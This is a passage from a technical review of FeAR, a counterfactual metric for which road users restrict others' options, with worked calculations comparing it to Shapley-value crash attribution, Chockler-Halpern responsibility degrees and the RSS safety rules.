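| Follower slows, leader accelerates | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Follower accelerates, leader slows gently | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A follower that accelerates takes away half of the leader's options, because the leader can no longer slow down without a collision. If the leader slows anyway, braking a third as hard as the follower accelerates, the two collide, and each has a positive score towards the other.

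George and colleagues treat each agent's collision separately and suggest that this could help divide the cost of repairs. If each vehicle had €1,000 of damage, the follower would pay €800 toward its own repairs and €500 toward the leader's, or €1,300 in all. The leader would pay the other €700.

A flaw in this division is that the leader's share of its own damage is 0.5 whether it speeds up, slows gently or brakes as hard as it can for no reason, because an agent's remaining options depend only on what the others do. Harder braking could raise only the leader's share of the follower's damage. A court would presumably want the leader's conduct to count towards both shares.

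The twelve cases also include a continuous version of the three-agent intersection, in which one agent approaches the middle agent from behind and another cuts across in front. As on the grid, their scores towards the middle agent (0.2 and 0.1) don't depend on whether or whom it hits. The paper calls accelerating, rather than braking, the socially optimal choice for the middle agent because it restricts the others less. But braking and hard acceleration both end in a collision, while gentle acceleration avoids one. The scores describe how much room an agent leaves to others, so one has to check for collisions separately.

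### Speeding up, slowing down and obstacles

Speeding up can be more courteous than slowing down, although people tend to blame whoever speeds up. In one pair of cases, two moving agents have crossing paths. One agent scores 0.1 (assertive) if it slows down and −0.2 (courteous) if it speeds up, because speeding up gets it out of the other's way sooner. The result depends on timing, since an agent further from the crossing point could speed up and arrive just as the other agent did, in which case slowing down could be the courteous choice. A rule that penalised all acceleration would therefore give the wrong result in some of these situations.

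To show that obstacles raise the scores between agents, the group placed the two accelerating agents in a corridor and added lane boundaries to the scene where one agent is caught in the middle. The scores rose in both cases.

George and colleagues state this as a general rule, but obstacles amplify a score only when they remove mostly options that the acting agent would have left open. Suppose a leader has ten equal options and a follower's acceleration blocks the five that involve slowing down. If walls on both sides remove four sideways options, the follower blocks five of the remaining six, and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If obstacles instead remove four of the slowing options, the follower blocks only one of the remaining six, and its score falls to 0.17.

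### Collisions that never happened

An experiment separate from the twelve cases varies both the actual behaviour and the expected behaviour (the norm). One pedestrian walks towards two others, who approach side by side. The researchers used the social force model to generate three patterns: everyone makes room, everyone roughly holds their course, or everyone moves to their left. Each pattern served in turn as the actual behaviour and as the norm.

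Most of the results are unsurprising. People are courteous if they make room when expected to hold their course, and assertive if they hold their course when expected to make room.

The results are stranger when all three actually move left and the norm is one of the other patterns. To score the lone pedestrian, FeAR replaces his swerve with the expected move, going straight on, and leaves the other two swerving. In this imagined scene, he walks into one of the pair. Agents that collide stop where they are, so the person he hits never gets in the way of her companion, who has more room as a result. His actual swerve avoids the collision but leaves the companion fewer options than in the imagined scene, so he gets a positive score, which counts as assertive.

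This happens because the expected moves are free of collisions only when everyone makes them. FeAR combines one agent's expected move with everyone else's actual moves, which can produce a crash. The paper uses this imagined collision to explain the score and doesn't treat it as a fault. But an investigator who found such a score in a real case would have good reason to discard it. One could detect these cases automatically by checking for agents that collide in the comparison scene but not in the actual one.

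### The choice of coordinates

On the grid, "all actions count equally" has a clear meaning because there are 17 of them. In a continuous space, the meaning depends on how one describes an action. The Delft group describes an acceleration by its magnitude and angle, but one could equally well use its forward and sideways components (x and y). The same set of accelerations has a different volume in each description.

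Suppose another agent's move blocks every acceleration up to half the maximum, in all directions. If the action space is measured by magnitude and angle, the move removes 50% of its volume, because half of the magnitudes are blocked at every angle. In x-y coordinates, the action space is a disc and the blocked part is a smaller disc with half the radius, so the move removes only 25% of the area. George and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their definition of volume. The table extends the comparison to other kinds of restriction, assuming that the whole action space would otherwise be feasible.

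| Blocked accelerations | Volume removed, by magnitude and angle | Area removed, by x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Up to half the maximum, all directions | 50% | 25% |
| From half the maximum upwards, all directions | 50% | 75% |
| All magnitudes, in a third of the directions | 33% | 33% |

Changing the coordinates can reverse the ranking of two agents as well as rescale their scores. Suppose one agent blocks all gentle accelerations and another blocks a third of the directions. The first is more assertive if we measure by magnitude and angle (0.50 against 0.33), but less assertive if we measure by x and y (0.25 against 0.33).

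The choice of coordinates can also change the score's sign if a move removes some options and opens others. Suppose the expected move would leave the affected agent all accelerations up to 80% of the maximum, and the actual move leaves it all those above 30%. In magnitude and angle, the agent's feasible volume falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so the score is 0.125, which is assertive. In x and y, its feasible area rises from 0.64 to 0.91, so the score is −0.42, which is courteous. When a move only removes options, the sign is the same in both systems.

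Neither description is obviously correct. With constant acceleration, equal areas in x-y coordinates correspond to equal areas of ground at the end of the window, so the x-y score roughly measures how much of the reachable ground an agent has lost. Measuring by magnitude and angle gives gentle accelerations more weight. A small patch of the disc around 1 m/s² counts four times as much as an equally large patch around 4 m/s². Justifying this weighting by saying that people mostly accelerate gently would require a judgement about which actions are likely, and FeAR is meant to avoid such judgements.

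The robot's score of 0.3 would probably be lower in x-y coordinates, because the U-turn mainly blocks gentle accelerations. For example, if the pedestrian's whole action space had been feasible beforehand and the robot had blocked exactly the lowest 30% of acceleration magnitudes, the score would fall from 0.30 to 0.09.

The score also depends on the maximum acceleration, a_max. A move that blocks every acceleration up to 2 m/s² scores 0.5 if a_max is 4 m/s² and 0.25 if it is 8 m/s². George and colleagues advise choosing such parameters to suit what the agents can do and how far ahead they plan. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same coordinates, maximum acceleration and time window. Within one study, an analyst who ranks drivers by their scores should check that the ranking stays the same when the coordinates change.

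### Looking back at a near-gridlock

To show how FeAR could help explain a complicated scene afterwards, the group constructed one with eight agents. Four of them, numbered 3 to 6, move past each other in a ring. Agent 4 has to make way for agent 3, agent 5 for agent 4, agent 6 for agent 5, and agent 3 for agent 6. If one of them stops, another runs into it, and if they are all too cautious, none of them gets through.

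Agents 1 and 2 move alongside agent 3. Agents 7 and 8 come from the opposite direction, one behind the other, and slow down before they reach agent 4's path. The expected moves come from the social force model.

Each of the four agents in the ring is assertive towards the agent in front of it but courteous towards the one on its right, because moving on clears that agent's way. Agent 4, for instance, has a positive score towards agent 5 and a negative score towards agent 3. George and colleagues conclude that this courtesy around the ring helps to prevent the gridlock, although an observer might blame the four agents for accelerating across others' paths. Agent 7, which looks harmless because it is slowing down, is assertive towards agent 8 behind it.

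Agents 1, 2 and 3 move almost identically, but their scores towards agent 7 are positive, zero and negative respectively. The paper attributes this to position, as agent 3 is closest to agent 7 and makes the most difference by moving on. The baselines may also contribute, since the social force model gives each agent its own expected move based on which agents are nearby.

Eight agents have 56 scores towards one another, so the group draws only the largest as arrows between agents. The arrows make it much easier to see who is restricting whom than the trajectories alone do. Checking that they point to the right agents is harder. The group built the scene to contain a ring of mutual dependence, and the scores recover it, which is encouraging. But the paper has no independent account of who was responsible, from human observers or another method, to compare the scores with.

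### FeAR as a surrogate safety measure

Crashes are rare, so traffic researchers often estimate danger from ordinary driving, using surrogate measures of safety. Two of these are time to collision and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Both apply only when paths meet. In one of the twelve cases, two agents accelerate past each other in opposite directions on parallel paths, so neither measure has a value. FeAR still gives each agent a score, because each removes some of the moves the other could have made. The agent that accelerates harder scores 0.2 and the other scores 0.1.

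George and colleagues therefore propose FeAR as a surrogate measure that applies in every context. Being able to calculate it in more situations doesn't make it a measure of danger. Showing that it is one would require evidence that places or drivers with high scores go on to have more crashes, which the paper doesn't test.

The constant-speed baseline also fails when two cars approach a junction at steady speeds and will collide in two seconds. The 2 s time to collision is a clear warning, but both FeAR scores are zero because each car is moving exactly as the baseline assumes. Strictly, an analyst should not use this baseline here, because expected moves must be free of collisions. However, a safety measure has to work in such scenes. The analyst could switch to a baseline in which one car yields, or look at the feasible volume itself. That volume would show the danger whatever the baseline,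 because holding speed leads to a crash and so accelerations around zero are infeasible.

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), who work at Honda Research Institute Europe on robots that move among people, deal with this situation differently in *Responsibility and Engagement*. They object that time to collision and similar measures don't show which agent resolved a conflict. They first predict how close the centres of two agents will come if both keep their present velocities. They divide this distance by the sum of the agents' radii and subtract the result from 1 to get the conflict potential, which is zero if the agents will miss each other. They then multiply the potential by a weight that rises from 0 at 12 s before the closest encounter to 1 at the encounter. If two agents with radii of 0.5 m will pass with centres 0.25 m apart, the potential is 0.75, and 6 s beforehand the weighted conflict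 is 0.375.

At each moment, the method compares the conflict with what it would have been if one agent had kept its previous velocity. Reducing the conflict counts as Responsibility, and increasing it counts as Engagement. When two agents hold a steady collision course, the conflict grows although neither has changed velocity, and the method attributes the growth to time. A high Responsibility value is usually good because it means that an agent helped resolve a conflict, while a high FeAR score means that an agent has restricted another.

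Probst and colleagues also tested whether their measure distinguishes a considerate robot from an inconsiderate one. A simulated robot crossed a 10 m square among 20 simulated pedestrians, 50 times for each of three control methods. Its median share of Responsibility was zero when it ignored everyone, about 3% when it could sense only 1 m ahead, and about 33% when it used the social force model. The zero follows from the definition, because that robot never changed course, but the gap between 3% and 33% is informative. FeAR would need this kind of test before anyone used it to grade vehicles. However, Probst and colleagues say they need recordings of real pedestrians before they can interpret particular values.

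### Vehicles and recorded traffic

The continuous version treats every agent as a point mass that can accelerate in any direction, with a square around it for detecting collisions. George and colleagues consider this suitable for pedestrians and for robots that can move sideways, but not for cars, whose direction of travel depends on their heading and steering limits. If a van parks right beside a stationary car, the model removes all sideways accelerations from the car's feasible options, although no car could have used them. In the cases where one agent follows another, the leader also has sideways options that a car would lack, so one can't carry the 0.5 over to real vehicles.

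An agent must also keep the same acceleration for the whole window, so it can't brake for half a second and then swerve. The paper mentions that an action could instead be a gradual change from one acceleration to another. The action space would then have four dimensions instead of two, and there would be more coordinate systems to choose from. The continuous version still covers only one window at a time.

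All the scenes in the paper are constructed, and the eight-agent scene is described as hypothetical. The paper's stated limitations do not include the absence of recorded traffic, but this absence matters for several of the proposed uses, such as searching large sets of recordings for scenes with high scores. In principle, it is straightforward to apply FeAR to a recording by working out each agent's acceleration in each window and calculating the scores from that.

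Measurement errors could be a serious problem, though, because one has to estimate acceleration from changes in position. With three positions half a second apart, each accurate to 10 cm, the estimated acceleration could be wrong by up to 1.6 m/s². A driver holding a steady speed could then appear to brake or accelerate noticeably, and receive a score for it.

No published study appears to have applied FeAR to recorded traffic. In their 2026 paper on groups, George and colleagues returned to the grid with 17 actions and used only simulated scenes. The nearest work on real data, *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility*, uses a different measure. It defines responsibility as how much an agent takes the welfare of others into account and, like FeAR, measures it by comparing what happened with what might have happened. To make predictions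 of where vehicles will go easier to interpret, it sorts the results into levels, builds them into a prediction model, and tests the model on nuScenes, a dataset of real traffic. Good results would support using counterfactual measures to describe real drivers, but they would not show that a loss of feasible accelerations is the right thing to measure.

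## Restrictions caused by several road users together

Individual FeAR changes one road user's action at a time, so it gives the wrong result when two road users block the same options. Suppose a cyclist is halfway along a narrow alley when two vans drive in from opposite ends. Either van alone would hit her whatever she did. If both vans had waited, as expected, she would have had six feasible actions, but now she has none.

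FeAR scores the first van by comparing what happened with a case in which that van waited and the second van still drove in. The cyclist has no feasible actions in either case, so the score is (0 − 0)/(0 + ε) = 0. The second van scores 0 for the same reason. The cyclist's score towards herself, which is the share of her options that remains, is 0/6 = 0. According to these scores, the other road users together removed all her options, but neither van removed any of them.

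This is causal overdetermination, in which each of several agents is enough to cause an outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. George and colleagues (2026) call the result a causal responsibility gap, because the group is causally responsible but no individual member is.

### Dividing responsibility between the vans

The proposed remedy, group FeAR, replaces the actions of both vans at once. If both wait, the cyclist has six options instead of none, so the pair's score towards her is (6 − 0)/6 = 1. The pair is fully responsible for her situation, but this score doesn't divide the responsibility between the vans.

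The Shapley value, which Mu and Najib used for the two vehicles in snow, can divide the group's score between the two vans. It averages what each van adds to the score over the two orders in which they can join the group. A van adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so each gets ½.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how close an agent came to being decisive. Their degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent. If someone wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote already matters, so each winning voter's degree is 1. In the alley, the outcome is that the cyclist has no feasible action. This outcome would depend on the first van if the second had waited, and vice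 versa, so k is 1 and each van's degree is ½.

The two methods agree here, but not in general. Shapley shares add up to the group's score, while the eleven voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6. Suppose the first van blocks three of the cyclist's options and the second van blocks the other three. If either had waited, she would have had three options left. Each van has a degree of responsibility of 1 and an individual FeAR of 1, but its Shapley share is still ½. So when two vans leave her with no options, their individual FeAR scores can add up to 0 or to 2, depending on whether they block the same options or different ones.

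The Shapley value is better for splitting a repair bill, because its shares add up to the whole. The degree of responsibility is more useful for finding out who could have changed the outcome, and according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), it qualitatively reflects how people assign responsibility. It also resembles the NESS test used in law, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the underlying definition of causation. Under the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. Each van is a cause under this test, because it suffices by itself.

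Timing can change the degree of responsibility. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of ½. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy's throw no longer counts as a cause. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object that if two assassins shoot at the same time, we would hold them equally responsible, whichever bullet arrives first. They model the events as a game, find the smallest groups that could have prevented the outcome, and divide the responsibility with the Shapley value. Group FeAR also treats the two vans alike, because it counts blocked options and ignores which van would reach the cyclist first.

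These numbers don't depend on what the drivers knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it believes before acting. Suppose the first driver has seen the cyclist and thinks there is a 10% chance that another van will enter the alley. His blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95, even though his degree of responsibility is only ½ once the second van enters.

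### Four kinds of influence

For a group G and an affected agent j outside it, the definition is

FeAR(G, j) = (n(s, A_G, j) − n(s, A, j)) / (n(s, A_G, j) + ε)

As before, n counts j's feasible actions and A lists everyone's actual moves. A_G is the same list, except that every member of G makes its expected move. The formula has no clipping function, so a courteous group can score far below −1, and anyone averaging group scores should clip them first. The 2026 paper misprints the clipping function for individual scores, and the printed version would turn every score into −1. George and colleagues give the correct version in their 2023 paper.

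Suppose a pedestrian would have ten feasible actions if everybody else stayed put. Six road users, A to F, move and together block four of these actions, leaving six. For simplicity, assume that each road user blocks the same actions whatever the others do.

| Blocked action | Who blocks it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | B and C |
| 3 | A and D |
| 4 | A, D, E and F |

George and colleagues distinguish four kinds of assertive influence, all of which occur here:

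- **Solo influence.** A restricts the pedestrian by itself. If A had stayed, she would have had seven options instead of six, so A's individual score is 1/7, or 0.14.
- **Coupled influence.** B and C each score 0 individually, because the other would still block action 2. Together they score 0.14.
- **Mediated influence.** D scores 0 individually because A blocks the same actions. If A stays, D makes a difference: the score is 0.14 for A alone and 2/8, or 0.25, for A and D together.
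- **Mediated coupled influence.** If A and D stay, neither E nor F makes a difference alone, but together they free action 4. This raises the group's score from 0.25 to 3/9, or 0.33.

The description of mediated coupled influence above fits the paper's own example, but the printed formula doesn't, because it compares each member's individual score with the mediating group's score.

### Ranking the agents in tiers

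George and colleagues use these influences to rank agents with a tiering algorithm:

1. Remove every agent with a negative individual score, since it is courteous.
2. Test the remaining agents one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on. If replacing a group's actions gives the affected agent more options, put its members in tier 1 and stop testing them.
3. Replace the actions of everyone in tier 1 with their expected moves, and search the remaining agents in the same way to find tier 2.
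4. Continue until a search finds nobody.

In the example, A enters tier 1 alone, and B and C enter it as a pair. When all three stay put, the pedestrian has eight options. D then frees action 3 and enters tier 2. E and F free action 4 and enter tier 3. The pedestrian then has ten options again, and the group's score is 4/10, or 0.40. The Shapley shares of that score give a different ranking.

| Agent | Individual FeAR | Tier | Shapley share |
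|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0.05 each |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0.07 |
| E and F | 0 | 3 | 0.02 each |

D has a larger Shapley share than B or C because it helps to block two actions, while B and C each help to block only one. D still ranks below them in the tiers because its behaviour matters only once A has held back. The tiers show which agents would have to hold back first, and an agent in tier 1 may have removed fewer options than one in tier 2.

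One weakness of the published algorithm, read literally, is that it can rank equivalent agents differently depending on the order in which it tests them. Suppose B and another agent, G, together also block a fifth action, so that C and G have equivalent roles. If the algorithm tests B and C first, it puts them in tier 1 and stops testing them, so G can only enter tier 2. If it tests B and G first, C ends up in tier 2.

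Removing courteous agents at the start can also bring back the responsibility gap. Suppose one agent gives the pedestrian two extra options but helps another agent block a third option. The first agent's individual score is negative, so the algorithm removes it and never replaces its action. The other agent then seems to have no influence, and the algorithm assigns no responsibility for the blocked option.

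### A robot among pedestrians

George and colleagues tried group FeAR on a simulated robot (agent 5) crossing the paths of seven pedestrians, where everyone is expected to stay put. The robot runs into pedestrians 2, 3, 4 and 7, but individual FeAR classifies it as assertive only towards pedestrians 3, 4 and 6. It misses pedestrian 2 because pedestrian 7 blocks the same actions of pedestrian 2 as the robot does, and it misses pedestrian 7 because pedestrian 2 and the robot have a coupled influence on pedestrian 7. Group FeAR classifies the robot as assertive towards all seven pedestrians.

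The next table shows the number of additional assertive agents that group FeAR identifies for each affected agent. It also compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Affected agent | Additional assertive agents | Individual FeAR and tiers (τ) | Tiers and Shapley values (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 1 | 2 | – | 1.00 |
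| Pedestrian 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Pedestrian 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Robot (5) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Pedestrian 6 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian 7 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Pedestrian 8 | 2 | – | 1.00 |

Group FeAR adds 14 influences in total. The additions are largest for pedestrian 7, who is in the middle of the scene. Two values of τ are missing because nobody is assertive towards pedestrians 1 and 8 under individual FeAR, although the robot and another pedestrian jointly restrict each of them.

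The tiers and the Shapley values agree closely, but this is weak evidence that either ranking is right. Both use the same group scores, and agreement on which agents aren't assertive at all also raises τ. The rankings differ mainly on coupled influences. The tiers always rank these equal to solo influences, while the Shapley values rank them higher when the robot is the affected agent and lower for pedestrians 2 and 7.

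### Where group effects are strongest

George and colleagues then simulated eight agents at an intersection in three types of scenario, with 250 cases of each:

- In the Aggressive scenario, agents start in random places and cross the intersection aggressively.
- In the Directed scenario, they start in fixed places on the left, cross gently to the right and then slow down.
- In the Random scenario, they start in the same places as in Directed but move in any direction at random.

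By design, the tiers contain at least as many assertive agents as individual FeAR identifies. The average number of extra agents was generally largest in Aggressive and smallest in Random. It shrank as the other agents got further from the affected agent, measured by the median number of cells between them along rows and columns. At larger distances, the difference disappeared in Directed and Random but not in Aggressive.

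The spread in agreement between the individual and group rankings was also much greater in Aggressive and narrowed with distance. George and colleagues suggest using this spread to detect complex group behaviour, because it doesn't require a model of how agents behave. They also suggest that places with strong group effects may need roundabouts, traffic signals or crowd control, since road users there have to coordinate.

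Directed and Random agents start in the same places and differ only in how they move, so comparing them isolates the effect of movement. Aggressive also changes the starting places, so its larger effects may not come entirely from aggressive movement. The agents don't react to one another, and the baseline is standing still even for agents meant to cross. These results show when individual and group scores diverge on a grid, but not how often road users block the same options in real traffic.

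### Sharing responsibility for simulated crashes

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to crashes directly. They also call their measure a degree of responsibility, but it isn't the one defined by Chockler and Halpern. It works as follows:

1. Choose a moment in the recording and a group of vehicles.
2. Let the group take its safest available actions at that moment, while the other vehicles do what they actually did.
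3. Let every vehicle drive as safely as possible from then on, and calculate the lowest achievable probability of a crash.
4. Repeat this for every group and moment, and add up each group's probabilities over time.
5. Use the Shapley value to find how much each vehicle's safer actions lower the total, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

The baseline is therefore the safest possible action, as in Mu and Najib's method, rather than the expected one. Niu and colleagues tested it by recreating three types of crash from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in the CARLA driving simulator.

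| Crash | Shares of responsibility | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cars driving side by side hits a stationary pedestrian | Car that hits the pedestrian 1, other car 0 | 3.0 s |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while another vehicle drives nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, other vehicle 0 | 88.5 s |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck's lane and collides with it | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.6 s |

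The motorcycle gets half the responsibility for the U-turn crash because it, like the car, could have prevented the crash by stopping. The score does not account for right of way, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller score should include law and convention. In the third crash, the truck gets no responsibility because the model only allows it to keep driving in its lane. If the truck could have avoided the SUV by braking, the same calculation would have given each vehicle 0.5. The result therefore depends heavily on which actions the model allows.

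In these tests, vehicles always end up where their actions should take them, so the lowest achievable crash probability is always 0 or 1. Under the definition, this means that only the moment when the crash becomes unavoidable affects the shares. Before then, everyone could still avoid the crash by driving safely, and afterwards no action can prevent it. A driver who cuts in dangerously but leaves others enough time to recover gets no responsibility for cutting in, even if the others then fail to react. Niu and colleagues say that their method doesn't yet cover chain collisions, such as those set off by a leading car's abrupt braking.

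None of the three crashes is overdetermined, since in each one at least one vehicle could have prevented the crash by itself. The method can also handle overdetermined crashes, such as the one in the alley, which happens unless both vans hold back. Each van therefore gets ½.

### Holding nobody or everybody responsible

Holding everyone nearby responsible avoids responsibility gaps but leads to the opposite error, which George and colleagues call a responsibility glut. Suppose a car is parked outside the alley. The group of both vans and the parked car has a score of 1 towards the cyclist, but the parked car contributes nothing. The tiering algorithm leaves the parked car out because it searches for the smallest groups that make a difference. Baier and colleagues require their groups to be minimal for a similar reason.

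Minimal groups can still be large. If twenty people in a crowd all block the same single option, the algorithm puts them all in tier 1, the same tier as someone who blocked an option alone. Punishing everyone in tier 1 equally would punish the crowd far too severely. George and colleagues therefore suggest using the tiers to identify the assertive agents and the Shapley value to divide penalties among them.

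The calculation may also rely on an alternative that the group could not have carried out. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, describe an alarm that leaves a human operator too little time to respond. In the model, aborting would have prevented the bad outcome, but the operator had no chance to abort, so responsibility should shift to whatever made the time so short. They would count an alternative only if the agent or group could have carried it out with the information, authority and resources available. Unlike agents on the FeAR grid, a real van travelling at 50 km/h can't stop at once, so a baseline of standing still could make two drivers responsible for not doing something impossible.

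People who could have prevented a collision may not have known how. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and both step towards the same wall. Either could have avoided the collision by stepping the other way, but neither knew what the other would do. Baier and colleagues would hold each of them causally responsible. Strategic responsibility requires knowing how to prevent the outcome, so they would not assign it to either person alone. They would assign it to the pair, because they assume that members of a group share what they know. This assumption is more suitable for a fleet of vehicles that communicate with each other than for two strangers in a corridor.

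### The growing number of combinations

For one affected agent and k others, the Shapley value requires 2^k group scores. That is 128 scores with seven others, as in the simulations, and 524,288 with 19 others. Each score requires testing all 17 of the affected agent's moves, so the calculation with 19 others takes about 8.9 million simulated joint moves. Individual FeAR needs at most 7,140 simulated joint moves to score all twenty agents towards one another.

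George and colleagues expect the tiering algorithm to reduce this work. In the example with six road users, it tests at most 24 groups, compared with 64 combinations for the Shapley value. The reduction depends on finding assertive agents early. If nobody has restricted the pedestrian, the algorithm tests all 63 possible groups before it stops. Testing everyone together first would often avoid this, because a score of zero for the whole group usually means that no smaller group restricted the pedestrian either.

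The method of Niu and colleagues also needs more memory and computing time as the number of vehicles grows, because it calculates the probability of a crash for every combination of vehicle positions and actions. In the first crash, two cars share 12 road cells and have up to four actions each, which gives 2,304 combinations per time step. The second crash has three vehicles on 8 cells, which gives 32,768 combinations, and analyzing it needed 17 times as much memory and about 30 times as much computing time. With eight vehicles on those 8 cells, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations.

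To reduce the number of groups, Niu and colleagues propose first finding the vehicles that could have lowered the crash probability by changing their own actions alone. The computation for this step grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, but the problem in the alley returns. Neither van could have prevented the crash alone, so this step identifies no responsible vehicles and leaves none to include in the Shapley value calculation.

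Their other shortcut estimates the crash probability from nearby vehicles only. If a vehicle's influence falls exponentially with its distance from the others, measured in links between neighbouring vehicles, the error shrinks exponentially as the neighbourhood grows. This shortcut doesn't miss the vans as long as both count as nearby. The same approach could work for group FeAR, since group effects weakened with distance in the simulations. The neighbourhood would have to be larger in aggressive traffic, where these effects reached further.

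## Where the metrics disagree with each other and with human and legal judgements of fault

RSS and FeAR can assign responsibility for the same crash to different drivers. Three cases show why. In the first, a car brakes for a child and the car behind hits it. In the second, a driver breaks an RSS rule to protect somebody else. In the third, a driver swerves away from one vehicle and hits another. The first and third cases come from George and colleagues.

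In the calculations below, all vehicles start at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The RSS limits are a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s², which give a safe following distance of 28 m. The FeAR time window is 2 s. To keep the arithmetic simple, we let each vehicle choose only a constant acceleration along its lane, from −8 to 8 m/s², a range of 16 m/s². A gap of 10 m then closes within the window if the rear vehicle's acceleration is at least 5 m/s² greater than the front vehicle's.

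### A car brakes for a child

A child has stepped onto the road and stands 17 m ahead of an automated car. The car brakes at 7 m/s² and stops just short of her. A driver 10 m behind holds his speed and runs into the car after 1.7 s.

RSS holds the driver behind responsible. He needed a gap of 28 m, so he should have been braking before the child appeared. The automated car only had to brake for the child, under the rule about avoiding crashes that others would cause, and to brake no harder than 8 m/s².

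The result is the same without the child. If a driver with an empty road ahead brakes at 7 m/s² to frighten a tailgater and the tailgater hits them, under RSS the tailgater is solely responsible because the braking stays within the limits.

The limit of 8 m/s² applies even when the car must brake harder to avoid hitting the child. If she is 12 m away, the car must brake at 9.4 m/s² to stop in time. At 8 m/s², it would hit her at 21 km/h. If the car brakes at 9.4 m/s² and the following driver runs into it, both have broken the rules and both are responsible under RSS.

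FeAR gives almost the opposite result if the expected move is to keep a constant speed. The following driver did that, so his score towards the automated car is zero, however close he was. On an otherwise empty road, the automated car's braking would score 0.54 towards him. If it had held its speed, he could have chosen any acceleration below 5 m/s², a range of 13 m/s². Because it braked, he had to brake harder than 2 m/s², which left a range of 6 m/s². The score is the fraction of the range he lost, (13 − 6)/13 = 0.54.

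If the driver behind had kept the full 28 m, the same braking by the car ahead would have scored only 0.06. His tailgating therefore raises the other car's score and leaves his own at zero, because FeAR does not measure how the gap became so short.

With the child on the road, the automated car's score falls to 0.08. FeAR compares the braking with an imagined scene in which the car holds its speed, hits the child after 1.1 s and stops instantly. That stop restricts the follower almost as much as hard braking does. The low score seems fair, but it depends on the odd assumption that hitting a child stops a car instantly. Constant speed is also not a valid baseline here, because it leads to a collision.

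### A driver brakes less than RSS requires

A driver is 27 m behind another car, 1 m short of the safe distance. After her response time, RSS requires her to brake at 4 m/s² or harder. A motorcyclist is 10 m behind her, so she brakes at only 2 m/s² to avoid a collision with him.

She has broken her duty towards the car ahead. If that car now brakes hard and she hits it, under RSS she is responsible, and her concern for the motorcyclist doesn't count. If nobody crashes, she has still broken a rule, but there is no crash to hold her responsible for.

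George and colleagues object that RSS can assign responsibility problematically in such cases, and they prefer a measure that rewards helpful departures from the expected move. If the expected move is to brake at 4 m/s², the driver's gentler braking raises the motorcyclist's range of options from 9 to 11. Her score towards him is (9 − 11)/9 = −0.22, which counts as courteous. Her score towards the car ahead is zero, because nothing that car could do would make the two collide within 2 s.

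The zero depends on the short window. Over 4 s, her score towards the car ahead would be 0.09, because that car could no longer brake harder than 6.6 m/s² without a collision. The RSS safe distance covers the whole time until both cars have stopped, so it accounts for this danger from the start. RSS also has a good reason to be strict, because the driver ahead can't see how close the motorcyclist is. If following drivers were allowed to brake less whenever it helped somebody else, he could no longer rely on the distance behind him.

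### A driver swerves into a neighbour

A van cuts in on a car from the left. The car's driver swerves right to avoid it and hits a taxi that is keeping to its lane.

RSS applies its rules to each pair of vehicles separately. Suppose a van's driver breaks his duty towards a car, and the car avoids the van by moving sideways into a taxi. That is not a legal way to escape the van, so the car's driver is responsible for the only collision. If he had stayed in his lane and the van had hit him, the van's driver would have been responsible. A driver who wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to let the van hit him, even if that crash would be much worse.

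FeAR gives the van a positive score towards the car and the car a positive score towards the taxi. This describes the events better than RSS does, because the van gets a score even though it touches no one. But the van's score towards the taxi is zero, like the blue car's towards the red one at the intersection. This is because FeAR keeps the car's swerve fixed when it calculates the van's effect on the taxi.

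The van's Shapley share under group FeAR is also zero, because replacing the car's move frees the taxi's options and replacing the van's move as well adds nothing. A person still has to decide how much of the responsibility for the taxi's damage belongs to the van for causing the swerve.

If the van left the car's driver no collision-free action, its FeAR score towards him is 1, and his share of responsibility for his own trajectory is zero. His score towards the taxi can still be positive, because FeAR compares his swerve with his expected move, even if that move would have let the van hit him.

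### The RSS response as the expected move

George and colleagues suggest using RSS's proper response as FeAR's expected move. In the child case, the automated car would then be expected to brake at 7 m/s² and the following driver at 4 m/s². The table compares this baseline with one of constant speed.

| Score | Constant speed as baseline | RSS response as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car towards the following driver | 0.08 | 0 |
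| Following driver towards the automated car | 0 | 1 |
| Gently braking driver towards the motorcyclist | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| Gently braking driver towards the car ahead | 0 | 0 |

FeAR now gives the same result as RSS in the child case. The automated car had to brake harder than 6.5 m/s² to avoid reaching the child within the window. But the following driver was holding his speed 10 m behind, so braking at 5 m/s² or more would have led to a collision with him. He therefore left the car no safe action. If he had braked at 4 m/s², the car could have stopped for the child without a collision in the window.

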